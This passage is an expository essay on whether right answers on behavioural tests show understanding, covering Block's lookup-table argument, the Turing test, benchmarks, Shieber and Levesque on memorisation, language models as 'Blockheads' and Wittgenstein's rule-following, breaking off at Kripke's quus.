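# Behavioural tests for understanding and what a finite set of answers can prove

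## What a test of understanding is supposed to show

A behavioural test measures only the responses of a person, animal or machine, not the process that produces them. Schools use such tests on pupils, psychologists on infants and apes, and AI laboratories on their models. The testers usually want to know whether the test-taker understands the subject, and they infer that it does from right answers to a limited number of questions.

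*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests, so the tutor concludes that the student has mastered the standard operations. The student then does no better than chance on arithmetic tests written by other instructors. Someone who understood arithmetic would be unlikely to do that, so the tutor looks for another explanation of the good marks. Perhaps the student cheated, or perhaps the tutor had been reusing questions and the student had memorised the answers. The student's original answers are still correct, but the tutor no longer has a reason to treat them as a sign of understanding.

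For a student with full marks, the tutor's original inference would have had three steps:

1. The test-taker answered every question in the set correctly.
2. Only understanding, or something that reliably accompanies understanding, would produce those answers.
3. So the test-taker understands the subject.

Anyone with the answer key can check premise 1. If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, either for certain or with high probability, depending on how strictly one takes "reliably". The dispute is over premise 2, a sweeping causal claim that rules out every other way of reaching the same answers, including memory, copying, luck, and a wrong rule that happens to agree with the right one on these questions. Whether premise 2 is true also depends on the test. A tutor who writes fresh questions every week has better grounds for it than one who hands out last year's paper, even if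 both tutors' students score 100%.

### Two accounts of understanding

Whether premise 2 is true depends partly on what understanding is. Philosophers often start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts fit together, but they agree on little else. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), written by a team from psychology, philosophy and computer science, sorts the proposals into two main families.

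On an ability-based account, understanding something means being able to do certain things with it, such as predicting its behaviour, solving problems about it or working out what would have happened under different conditions. One source of this view is Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word lies in its use. On that idea, a person understands "bottle" if they can use the word appropriately in different contexts, whatever is going on in their head. On a model-based account, understanding something means having the right internal representation or procedure, for instance a mental model of how one quantity depends on another.

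Suppose brain research showed that someone's brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation, but that this person often misapplies the law. Most people would hesitate to say that the person understands it, which is a problem for an account that considers only internal representations. An ability-based account has to explain why rote memory falls short of understanding when the memorised answers are all correct. Some theorists add to one of these accounts a requirement that the ability or representation have the right history, or that conscious experience accompany it.

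The two accounts also differ over how right answers relate to understanding. Chen and colleagues distinguish what constitutes understanding from what is only evidence of it. In football, scoring more goals than the other side constitutes winning the match, while having most of the possession is only evidence, and sometimes poor evidence, that a team is winning. On the model-based account, right answers are always like possession, because the understanding is inside the test-taker and the answers are at best evidence of it. On the ability-based account, answering well is at least part of what understanding is.

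Even for someone who accepts the ability-based account, the three-step inference is mostly unsafe, because an ability covers more than the questions on a test. Someone who can add can add numbers that nobody has ever put to them, so twenty correct sums are only a sample from that ability, if they come from it at all. As Chen and colleagues observe, AI researchers use scores on a set of reasoning problems to attribute or deny reasoning in general, and show little interest in mastery of those particular problems. Licensing bodies similarly tend to treat a high score on the bar exam as good evidence of the legal understanding that a lawyer needs. Only someone who thought that understanding consisted in the score itself could skip the step from answers to ability.

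### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Chen and colleagues use a small invented example to show how much turns on the choice of account. Two systems take a number of seconds and return the distance that an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP is a lookup table, a stored list of questions with their answers, which it consults without working anything out. Its entries are measured falls for one second, two seconds and so on. EQUATION computes the distance from a formula:

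d = ½gt²

Here d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. EQUATION gives 19.6 metres for two seconds and 44.1 metres for three.

On one assessment, LOOK-UP gives the correct distance for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for 76%. LOOK-UP does better because the entries in its table come from real falls, which include the effect of air resistance. EQUATION uses a formula for a fall through empty space, so it somewhat overestimates how far an object falls in air.

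Two imaginary scientists accept all these figures but still disagree. Dr Benchmark thinks performance on the test is at least part of understanding, so ranks LOOK-UP higher. Dr Decode treats the scores as indirect evidence of understanding and ranks EQUATION higher because of its internal structure.

Dr Decode is right on the model-based account. EQUATION contains the relation between time and distance, which is that distance quadruples when time doubles. A clever reader could work out this relation from the pairs of numbers in LOOK-UP, but the table does not state it. This verdict does not depend on the size of the gap in the scores, which is seven points.

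The ability-based verdict depends on which ability is being tested. LOOK-UP wins if the ability is doing well on this assessment, but a tester interested in the ability to predict how far things fall can ask about 2.5 seconds. EQUATION returns 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP fails because it has no entry for that time. The verdict then favours EQUATION, and nobody has had to look inside either system. LOOK-UP's score of 83% depended partly on which times the assessment used. If half of them had fallen between the table's entries, LOOK-UP could not have scored above 50%. This is why testers value unfamiliar questions, especially out-of-distribution questions, which differ systematically from those the test-taker learned from.

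Once the test includes unlisted times, both accounts imply that EQUATION understands falling objects better, but not how much it understands. Its formula would make bad predictions for a feather in a draughty room. Chen and colleagues ask whether good predictions in a vacuum would justify crediting it with some understanding of falling objects in general, or only of something narrower, such as medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. More tests can make the answer more precise, but any claim about an ability goes beyond the tests done so far, which is partly why even people who care mainly about performance sometimes want to see how a system works.

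### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists describe the gap between an ability and its display with two terms that the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965. Competence is the underlying ability, in Chomsky's case a speaker's knowledge of a language. Performance is what the speaker shows under particular conditions. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives everyday examples. Native speakers of English occasionally say "swimmed", and they lose their way in a sentence with several nested clauses. They know the grammar, but their attention slips or they run out of working memory. When someone who speaks only English cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin, the knowledge is missing. A tester who recorded only whether the listener followed the sentence would score the nested English sentence and the Mandarin one the same way.

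Infants' performance can understate their competence. Babies drop their favourite toys without apparent concern, but this may reflect poor control of their hands rather than ignorance that unsupported objects fall. To avoid relying on hand control, psychologists staged puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The infants stared longer at the floating object, as if surprised. Firestone concludes that they knew about gravity all along. But staring is also behaviour, and reading it as surprise is an interpretation, so the experiment is still a behavioural test, though a better one than watching babies drop toys.

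A fairer test can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees raised around people do not start speaking English, but that may be because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. One research project therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the syntax, which makes it safer to say that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

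The arithmetic student is the opposite case, where performance overstates competence. The student got high marks with little or no grasp of arithmetic because the test conditions were favourable (the tutor may have recycled questions). This is the error that matters for the three-step inference, which argues from right answers to understanding, whereas the infants' case warns against inferring a lack of understanding from wrong answers. Firestone also notes the general point behind the student's case, that two test-takers can perform alike for different underlying reasons.

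### Turing's test and AI benchmarks

The best-known behavioural test comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too vague, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing or hearing them, and has to decide which is which, while the machine tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as in a version without a machine, in which a man tries to pass for a woman. He also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure is a forecast and not part of the criterion.

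Turing compared the imitation game to a viva voce, an oral exam that teachers use to discover whether someone really understands a thing or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his sample exchange, the examiner asks a poet why "a summer's day" in his sonnet could not be "a spring day". The poet answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner says that "a winter's day" would scan, and the poet replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Each question responds to the previous answer, so a prepared speech is of little use.

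According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test*, Turing took doing well in the imitation game to be sufficient for thinking but not necessary, and so not a definition of it. The strictest version of that claim is that nothing without intelligence could possibly pass. One challenge to it is the philosopher Ned Block's imagined machine, which converses entirely from stored replies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* defends a weaker reading, in which a pass is evidence that makes intelligence more probable. The strength of that evidence varies greatly with how long the questioning lasts, how skilled the interrogator is and how many times the machine has played.

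Some large language models now pass the Turing test. These are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had interrogators chat for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time. The interrogators chose OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games when it was instructed to play a shy, slangy young person who knew internet culture, and in 36% without that character. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time, which shows that they were not just guessing.

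The result is weak evidence of understanding, though. The same model roughly doubled its success by playing a character who used slang, which probably did not improve its grasp of any subject. The interrogators also questioned it much less closely than in Turing's viva. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%.

Much of the evidence about AI models comes instead from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Developers use them to compare models with one another and with people. *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya's article for Science News, describes a popular benchmark, Massive Multitask Language Understanding, which has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 topics, including anatomy and law. The word "understanding" in its name presupposes the conclusion of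 the three-step inference. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has warned against naming benchmarks after general abilities, because a model that outperforms people on such a benchmark does not necessarily outperform them in the ability itself. Even 16,000 right answers would establish only premise 1.

Benchmarks are popular partly because they are practical. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) notes that a tester can apply a behavioural test to any system, including one whose owner keeps its workings private, and can in principle compare the result with human scores. The drawback is that a right answer may come from memorised test items or superficial cues in the wording.

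They also warn of errors in both directions. One is anthropomorphism, reading human abilities into a model's output too readily. The other, which the primatologist Frans de Waal named anthropodenial, is dismissing a capacity because the test-taker does not exercise it in a recognisably human way. For example, language models became notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry", and many people took this as proof that the models could not count. But a language model receives text in chunks called tokens, not letter by letter, and "strawberry" may arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry". Grzankowski and colleagues therefore compare the failure to a limit of perception, closer to poor eyesight than to an inability to count.

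## Lookup tables that answer every question correctly

LOOK-UP failed when a tester asked about 2.5 seconds because its table had no entry for that time. The obvious fix is to add that entry, then keep adding entries until nobody can find a gap. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined doing this for conversation in general. The machine would store a sensible reply to anything anyone might say to it, so it would pass any behavioural test conducted in words, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence at all.

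### Block's argument

Block first looks for the strongest behavioural definition of intelligence to attack. Intelligence here means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people. Defining it as passing the Turing test would make it depend on how gullible the interrogators are, and people can be very gullible. ELIZA, a program of about two hundred lines by Joseph Weizenbaum, picked key words such as "father" out of what people typed and returned stock questions about them. Weizenbaum's secretary still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

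Block takes the interrogator out of the definition of intelligence and requires only that the replies be sensible. The definition also has to cover people who could reply sensibly but don't, because they are paralysed or pretending to be stupid, so Block makes intelligence a capacity, which someone can have without using it. In the revised definition, intelligence (or at least conversational intelligence) is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". The last phrase stops a machine from qualifying merely because its questioners happened to ask easy questions.

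The argument against this definition runs as follows:

1. If the definition is right, anything with the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever people type is intelligent.
2. English has a finite number of words, so a person can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences in an hour.
3. A large team with enough time and money could therefore, in principle, list every such string that reads as a conversation in which at least one party talks sense.
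4. A simple machine that searched this list would have the capacity that the definition requires.
5. That machine would not be intelligent.
6. So the definition is wrong.

The interrogator types sentence A. The machine finds all the strings on its list that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator types C, and the machine picks a string that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write them all in the character of a particular person, and Block suggests an Aunt Bertha. In a more compact version, the team stores a tree of remarks. They write one reply to each thing the interrogator might say first, then, below each reply, one answer to each thing the interrogator might say next, and so on.

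The argument depends mostly on premise 5. According to Block, the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because it only matches strings, and the wit in its replies comes from the people who wrote them. Block admits that he can't fully explain what the machine lacks, beyond a certain "richness" of information processing. But the counterexample works without a full explanation, just as one could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive without having a better definition.

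Block also draws a positive conclusion, which he calls psychologism: whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. Two systems could respond identically to every actual and possible input, yet one might be intelligent and the other not. Psychologism requires only that at least one kind of processing can't amount to intelligence, and Block's example is string-searching. It doesn't rule out intelligence that works differently from ours. If Martians talked like people but processed information quite differently, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

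Before Block, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy wrote in 1956 that one could in principle build a machine with a complete set of arbitrarily chosen responses to all possible inputs. They thought it would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking but not the usual idea of it. Block turned the remark into an argument and spent most of his paper on objections.

### Echoes and relays

One objection is that the argument proves too much. If the machine's replies are really its programmers' work, then so is everything any machine does, since people build them all. Block answers that building a machine that can solve problems is different from writing down the solutions. If people gave a machine general methods for learning and reasoning, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is, whatever the parents contributed. But when the string-searcher makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the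 programmer who thought of that pun as a reply to that conversation.

Others might object that Block is giving the word "intelligent" a new meaning, because people normally judge intelligence by what someone can do. Block replies with the example of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, moving second against A and first against B. Jones repeats each of A's moves against B and each of B's moves against A, so the grandmasters are in effect playing each other, but anyone watching a single board sees Jones play brilliant chess. When people learn how he does it, and that he got the trick from a comic book, they stop treating the games as evidence of genius without changing what they mean by "intelligent".

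The chess story supports Block on the meaning of the word, but Jones is easier to catch than the string-searching machine because he has no moves to play if grandmaster B leaves. Block draws a similar contrast with a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies only because someone at the other end hears the questions, whereas the people who wrote the table never hear them. Examiners can stop people like Jones by banning phones from the exam hall, but a ban would not affect a candidate who had memorised the whole table.

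Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects Block's argument, agreeing that the machine isn't intelligent but blaming its linguistic behaviour rather than the processing behind it. On this view the example supports a version of behaviourism, and the processing could be chaotic without this mattering to psychology. The behaviour can be faulty in several ways. For example, a table finished last year can't answer questions about this morning's news, and a table written for one-hour conversations runs out after an hour. Block replies that the programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has missed the last twenty-five years of news, and that people too would fail a long enough test, since they die. The two sides disagree about whether a larger table could always fix such faults. If it could, nothing would be wrong with the behaviour, and only the processing could explain why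 the machine isn't intelligent.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that the machine is unintelligent. Programmers often speed up software by "unrolling" a loop, which means writing out a step three times, for example, instead of telling the computer to repeat it three times. Suppose someone had an accurate computer model of Aunt Bertha's mind, as intelligent as she is, and ran it for only an hour. In that hour it could receive only a finite number of different inputs. An automatic procedure could therefore unroll the model, without ever changing its behaviour, into an enormous set of nested instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this, reply with that", which is Block's table. McDermott can find no plausible point in the unrolling at which the intelligence disappears, and concludes that the table has whatever mental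 states the original model had.

This argument has the same weakness as other arguments from small steps. No single hair marks the point at which a man goes bald, but some men are bald. The procedure must also work out what Bertha would say to every possible remark before it can fill in the replies. A defender of Block can say that the thinking happens while the table is being built, and that the finished table holds only the results. Still, McDermott shows that premise 5 is less obvious than the toaster comparison makes it seem. People who find the verdict irresistible may be picturing a clerk who looks up answers without understanding them, when they should be comparing the whole system with a person.

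### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagines sitting in a room with a rule book that identifies Chinese symbols only by their shapes. People outside pass in messages in Chinese, and Searle, who knows no Chinese, follows the book to produce replies that they take for a native speaker's. He concludes that following the rules does not produce understanding in a person or a computer.

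The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes a summary in which the rule book stands for a computer program and the boxes of symbols for its database, though writers sometimes treat the book as another lookup table. The argument applies to any program, however sophisticated. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives one of its two key claims as "syntax doesn't suffice for semantics", meaning that manipulating symbols by rules is never enough to understand what they mean. Searle is therefore arguing that no computer understands by virtue of its program. Block attacks only one very stupid program, and believes that some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent. So someone can accept Block's argument and reject Searle's, and the size of the table matters much more to Block's.

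### How large the table would be

Block gives a rough estimate of the size. The psychologist George Miller and colleagues had put the number of grammatical twenty-word sentences in English at about 10³⁰. Suppose that only 10¹⁵ of them make sense, a figure that Block calls utterly arbitrary, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences. With 10¹⁵ possibilities at each of 100 places, the number of strings is

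(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

If each sentence in a conversation can be any of 10¹⁵ sentences, a table of all possible 100-sentence conversations has (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of particles in the observable universe. A tree that stores only one reply to each remark needs less room. If the interrogator contributes 50 of the 100 sentences, the tree has (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ complete paths, which is still too many for anyone to build.

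These numbers are probably too low, since interrogators can type things that make no sense. McDermott allows the judge up to 500 characters per turn, mostly ordinary words with a few invented ones, and counts roughly 3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs. The observable universe has a volume of about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths (the Planck length is the scale below which physicists' usual notions of distance break down). The entries for the judge's first turn alone would therefore not fit in the universe, even at one per cubic Planck length. For fifty turns McDermott gives about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes. Multiplying 10³⁶⁷ by itself fifty times gives 10¹⁸³⁵⁰, but the argument holds with either figure.

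Each extra turn multiplies the size of the table by the number of things the judge might say, so the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. In the 1960s, computer scientists came to see that nearly every problem people want to solve is computable in principle, so the more useful question is which problems a machine can solve with a feasible amount of time and memory. Exponential growth usually makes a method infeasible, and a complete lookup table for conversation is about as infeasible as a method can be.

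This suggests rescuing the behavioural definition by adding a compactness condition, which requires the right answers to come from a store far smaller than a list of all the answers. Someone who can add meets the condition easily, because a short procedure covers an unlimited number of sums. Block's machine fails it completely, because its store is a list of all the answers.

Block anticipated this objection, partly because the philosopher Daniel Dennett had raised it, and has several replies. The simplest is that the machine needs only to be logically possible. The definition is a claim about what intelligence is, so one conceivable case of the capacity without the intelligence refutes it, even if the laws of physics rule that case out.

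Block also argues that anyone who adds a ban on exponential search or storage to the definition has accepted psychologism, the view that identical behaviour can be intelligent in one system and unintelligent in another. This is because the ban is a condition on what happens inside the machine.

The ban is also hard to state fairly. If a system only has to delay the explosion until the test ends, a trimmed-down table might qualify. A ban on all exponential methods might exclude people, since human brains may also rely on methods that work only because the problems are short. Block also thinks that a condition added to exclude one counterexample is likely to face another. For example, a computer that predicted Aunt Bertha's typing by tracking every particle in her body might need no exponential search, but Block doubts that it would be thinking.

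### Testing for compactness

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) accepts that Block is right in principle and that the definition needs a condition on storage. Shieber does not find the condition arbitrary, because it precisely expresses the requirement that the machine should not have memorised its answers. He claims that a judge can check this internal condition just by asking questions.

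The idea comes from interactive proofs in computer science, in which a verifier becomes convinced of a claim by asking a prover unpredictable questions. Suppose the prover claims that two huge networks of dots and lines have different structures, and the verifier has no practical way to check. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks at random, scrambles the positions of its dots and asks which network it came from. If the structures differ, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same, the scrambled copy gives no clue and the prover has to guess. A prover who guesses will be right in one round with probability 1/2, and in all of k rounds with probability 1/2ᵏ. After 100 correct answers, the verifier has no logical proof that the structures differ, but no reasonable grounds to doubt it.

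Shieber applies the same reasoning to a capacity. Say that a machine has a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks. The judge tries k sequences, chosen at random, and the machine handles at least three quarters of them. The probability that a machine without the capacity would do this well by luck is less than

e^(−k/16)

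For 100 sequences this is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 10²⁷. The sample therefore gives very strong evidence about conversations that never took place.

A machine that only had to produce the replies in one transcript would need storage proportional to the transcript's length. To cover half of everything the judge might have said, a memorising machine needs storage that grows exponentially with that length. Shieber estimates the universe's storage capacity by assuming one bit for every cube with sides of 10⁻³⁵ metres in a volume of 10⁷⁹ cubic metres. That comes to 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which Shieber rounds up to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so there are about 2⁶⁷⁰ different English texts of 670 characters, which is a little more than 10²⁰⁰. A memorising machine as large as the universe is therefore limited to 670 characters, or about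 140 words, which people can say in less than a minute.

The estimate is not very sensitive to the physics. Even if it understated the storage capacity of the universe by a thousand orders of magnitude, the limit would rise to only about 800 words, or less than five minutes of talk. Block had suggested that infinitely divisible matter might let the tapes fit inside a head, but Shieber points to work in quantum gravity indicating that any region can hold only a limited amount of information, however finely its matter divides. In *There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines* (2014), Shieber also accounts for the time signals need to travel through such a large memory. According to Shieber's blog post *…“blockhead” argument…*, this lowers the limit to a few seconds.

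Block's point about the definition stands, but a judge can tell from the physics whether a machine has memorised its replies, without looking inside it. Shieber concludes only that Block's argument fails to refute the claim that passing the Turing test proves intelligence, and some other argument might still refute it.

The method also depends on how the judge picks the questions, because the probabilities above assume a random and independent choice from everything someone might say. Real judges choose topics, and Shieber describes the "cooked demo", in which a tester keeps to subjects that the machine's builders have prepared for. The transcript looks excellent to anyone who reads it later, but it is not evidence of the machine's general capacity. Only the tester knows how the questions were chosen. In a version of Jones's chess trick, a six-line program can take part in two Turing tests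 at once by passing each judge's messages to the other, so that both judges find themselves talking to an intelligent human.

### Adding numbers from a book

Conversation is hard to use in this kind of argument because nobody can say exactly which replies are sensible. Levesque's *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) uses arithmetic instead, where the right answer is not in dispute. In the paper's thought experiment, a person who can't add sits in a room with a book. People outside pass in a list of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person has to pass back the sum.

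Book A is a lookup table for adding twenty numbers. It has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. A person using it turns to the chapter given by the first number, then to the section given by the second, and after the twentieth number finds the answer printed. Levesque grants that someone who follows Book A is not adding, even after memorising the whole book. But Book A would need 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at 10¹⁰⁰, a generous figure, so each atom would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ entries.

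A partial copy of Book A would almost certainly fail a random test. Levesque took 10²⁰ entries to be about the limit of what engineers could build in 2009. There are 10²⁰⁰ possible lists of twenty numbers, so the chance that such a table contains a randomly chosen one is 1 in 10¹⁸⁰. A tester who picks one list at random and gets the right sum can therefore rule out Book A.

Book B is a pamphlet. It contains a ten-by-ten table with the sum of every pair of single digits, and four short procedures:

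- The first uses the table to find the sum of two digits.
- The second uses the first to add a digit to a three-digit running total.
- The third repeats the second down a column of twenty digits.
- The fourth starts with the rightmost column, writes down the last digit of its total, carries the rest to the next column and works leftwards until it has the complete answer.

Levesque claims that anyone who memorises Book B has learned to add such lists, even someone who has never heard of addition and doesn't realise the symbols are numbers.

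Book B also has a table, so the use of a table alone does not distinguish it from Book A. Levesque also describes a Book C, whose reader consults a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. The reader feeds in the twenty numbers one by one and keeps track of the running total and the carried digits. The device needs 10²⁰ entries, but Levesque still counts this as addition, carried out in base ten billion instead of base ten. If the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, however, someone with the same device would just be looking up the answer. The cases differ in whether the procedure extends. With another page or so, Books B and C would handle lists of any length, whereas Book A would need a new level, ten billion times the size of the old book, for every extra number.

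Levesque then returns to the Chinese room. A common response to Searle is that the person does not understand Chinese but the whole system of person and book does. Searle answered by imagining that the person memorises the book and so becomes the whole system, but still understands no Chinese. Levesque replies that this depends on the book. Anyone who memorised certain books would learn Chinese from them, and Searle needs one that produces perfect Chinese without teaching it. Levesque argues that no book of this kind exists even for adding twenty numbers, so he sees no reason to believe in one for a long, unrestricted conversation.

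The argument is strong for arithmetic. If the table is too big to exist, a reader with no outside help has to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together. If the method gives the right sum for every list, it is hard to think of a reason not to call it adding, however odd it looks. Levesque compares this to a multiplication method discovered in 1962, which is much faster than the one taught in schools and looks nothing like it, but is still multiplication. For Chinese the argument is only suggestive, as Levesque more or less admits, because nobody knows what the book would contain. Ruling out a list of answers shows that the room must use some more compact method, but not that every compact method that works would count as understanding.

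### A definition or evidence

Block and the defenders of behavioural tests can both be right, because they are mostly arguing about different claims. One logically possible machine is enough to refute a definition of intelligence, which has to hold in every possible case, but a claim about evidence only has to hold in the cases a tester is likely to meet. A candidate who guesses at random has about a 1 in 10⁶⁰ chance of scoring full marks on a hundred questions with four options each, and examiners are right to ignore that possibility. Someone using a conversation as evidence can ignore Block's machine for much the same reason.

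The lookup-table objection may not apply to Turing, who did not offer a definition of thinking. McDermott cites the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who argue that Turing needed to claim only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in the imitation game thinks. According to *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, Turing's remarks in a 1952 broadcast suggest a reply to machines like Block's, based on the practical limits of storage. If a pass is only evidence of intelligence, as the philosopher James Moor holds, a tester who later found a lookup table inside the machine could withdraw the verdict without contradiction.

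Block's machine shows that logic alone never guarantees premise 2 of the three-step inference, which says that right answers come from understanding. It gives a tester a practical reason to doubt the premise only where a lookup table for the test could exist, and for many tests one easily could. The correct letters for the 16,000 four-option questions in Massive Multitask Language Understanding fit in 4 kilobytes, and an ordinary phone can easily store the questions too. The arithmetic student whose tutor kept reusing old questions would have needed an even smaller table.

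How well a test guards against memorised answers depends on how many questions the tester could have asked, which can be far more than the number actually asked. A lookup table can pass a test of sixteen thousand published questions by storing their answers. It would almost certainly fail a single question that asked for the sum of twenty ten-digit numbers, provided the tester chose them at random, because there are far too many possible questions of this kind to store.

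### Whether language models are lookup tables

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) proposes a null hypothesis, an assumption to hold until evidence overturns it, that a language model is a "Blockhead". This is the usual nickname for Block's machine. Millière and Buckner take the hypothesis seriously partly because experiments have shown that neural networks can memorise the labels of millions of items even when the labels are random and there is no principle to learn. The New York Times and others have also sued OpenAI over models that reproduced long passages of copyrighted text word for word. Training data drawn from much of the internet may well include a test question along with its answer.

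The strict version of the hypothesis is false because no model is large enough to hold a reply to every possible conversation, for the reasons that Shieber and McDermott give. Models probably can't even store all of their training text. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, or almost thirty tokens per parameter. A model can still memorise text on a large scale, but it has to store only some of the text or compress it. Millière and Buckner conclude that language models are more than Blockheads, because they can blend patterns from their training text into something new as well as repeat passages.

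In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) argues that if a model succeeds on out-of-distribution questions, for which a table like LOOK-UP has no entry, then retrieval of stored pairs can't fully explain its success. Yetman proposes that models also use representations, which are internal states that carry information about some feature of the world or the input and help cause behaviour that stays reliable when conditions change.

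One of Yetman's examples is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on millions of records of the board game Othello. The records listed only the moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. The model learned to continue a game with a legal move 99.99% of the time. The researchers then trained it again on a set of games that left out a quarter of the game tree, so it never saw a large share of the possible positions. It still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time when tested on the full range of games. A table of memorised sequences would have had no entry for many of those positions. However, the test only measured whether moves were legal, and legal moves are much easier to find than good ones.

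In a different sort of test in 2022, Patel and Pavlick gave a language model sixty examples that paired a colour's numerical code with its name, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among the model's three most likely answers 34% of the time, against 13% when the pairings were random. The model might have remembered the standard codes from its training, so the researchers also shifted all the pairings together, which gave every code an unfamiliar name but preserved the relations between the colours. The model did just as well, at 36%. That score is far from mastery of colour, but memorised pairs would have produced wrong answers in the shifted version.

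Some sceptics have retreated to a looser kind of table, which retrieves the entry most like the input when there is no exact match. Yetman illustrates this with a toy English-to-French translator that files words by the pairs of letters in them. It has stored "cat" with *chat* and "kitten" with *chaton*. Given the new word "kitty", it matches most of the letter pairs to "kitten" and answers *chaton*, a reasonable translation. Yetman replies that such a system is no longer an alternative to representation, because its filing scheme is itself a stored representation of features of the input.

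That may be so, but Yetman leaves open whether such representations bring understanding, and the toy translator gives a reason to hesitate. It is compact and can handle words outside its list, but it would translate "kitchen" as *chaton*, because "kitchen" shares three letter pairs with "kitten" and none with "cat".

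## Many rules fit any finite set of answers

A compact rule can work for some questions and fail for others, as the toy translator's did. Such rules are easy to produce. Suppose a pupil has to write out a sequence and starts with 2, 4, 6. The obvious rule is to double the position in the sequence, but the pupil's rule might also be

f(n) = 2n + c(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)

Here n is the position and c is any fixed number. At each of the first three positions, one of the brackets is zero, so the formula gives 2, 4 and 6 whatever c is. At the fourth position it gives 8 + 6c, which is 8 if c is 0, 14 if c is 1 and 2 if c is −1. With the right value of c, the fourth number can be any number.

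If the pupil writes 8, the teacher can rule out every formula in this family except doubling. But multiplying the last term by (n−4) gives a new family that fits all four answers, with 10 + 24c in fifth place. Another factor can be added in the same way after each further answer. Each answer therefore rules out infinitely many rules but still leaves infinitely many. The compactness condition doesn't exclude these rules, because they are not lists of answers.

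### The pupil, quus and grue

Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learned to write number sequences on command. Given the order "+2", he writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil replies that he went on in the same way. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally understands "+2" as other people would understand an order to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up to 3000.

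Philosophers disagree about the purpose of the example. *Wittgenstein on Going On* (Ginsborg, 2020) describes two established readings. On the first, the pupil's behaviour up to 1000 fits any number of rules, so it can't show which one he was following. Looking into one's own mind doesn't help either, since a teacher who says "+2" doesn't at that moment think of writing 1868 after 1866. On the second, John McDowell's, the puzzle comes from assuming that we have to infer the rule from outside, like an observer who had never counted in twos. People who share the practice can recognise that someone is adding two. Ginsborg objects that McDowell treats the pupil as someone who already grasps the rule, when the pupil is still learning it. On Ginsborg's view, the ability to go on with a series comes before any grasp of rules, and 1004 is wrong simply because it doesn't fit what the pupil wrote before.

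The first reading gives testers the warning that matters, because the pupil wrote about five hundred correct numbers and his rule then gave a wrong one. McDowell's reply reassures testers only if they already have reason to believe that the test-taker shares their practice.

In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke drew a more radical problem from these passages. Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers below 57, and now has to work out 68 + 57. The person answers 125. A sceptic replies that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" the person has always meant a different function, quus:

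x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

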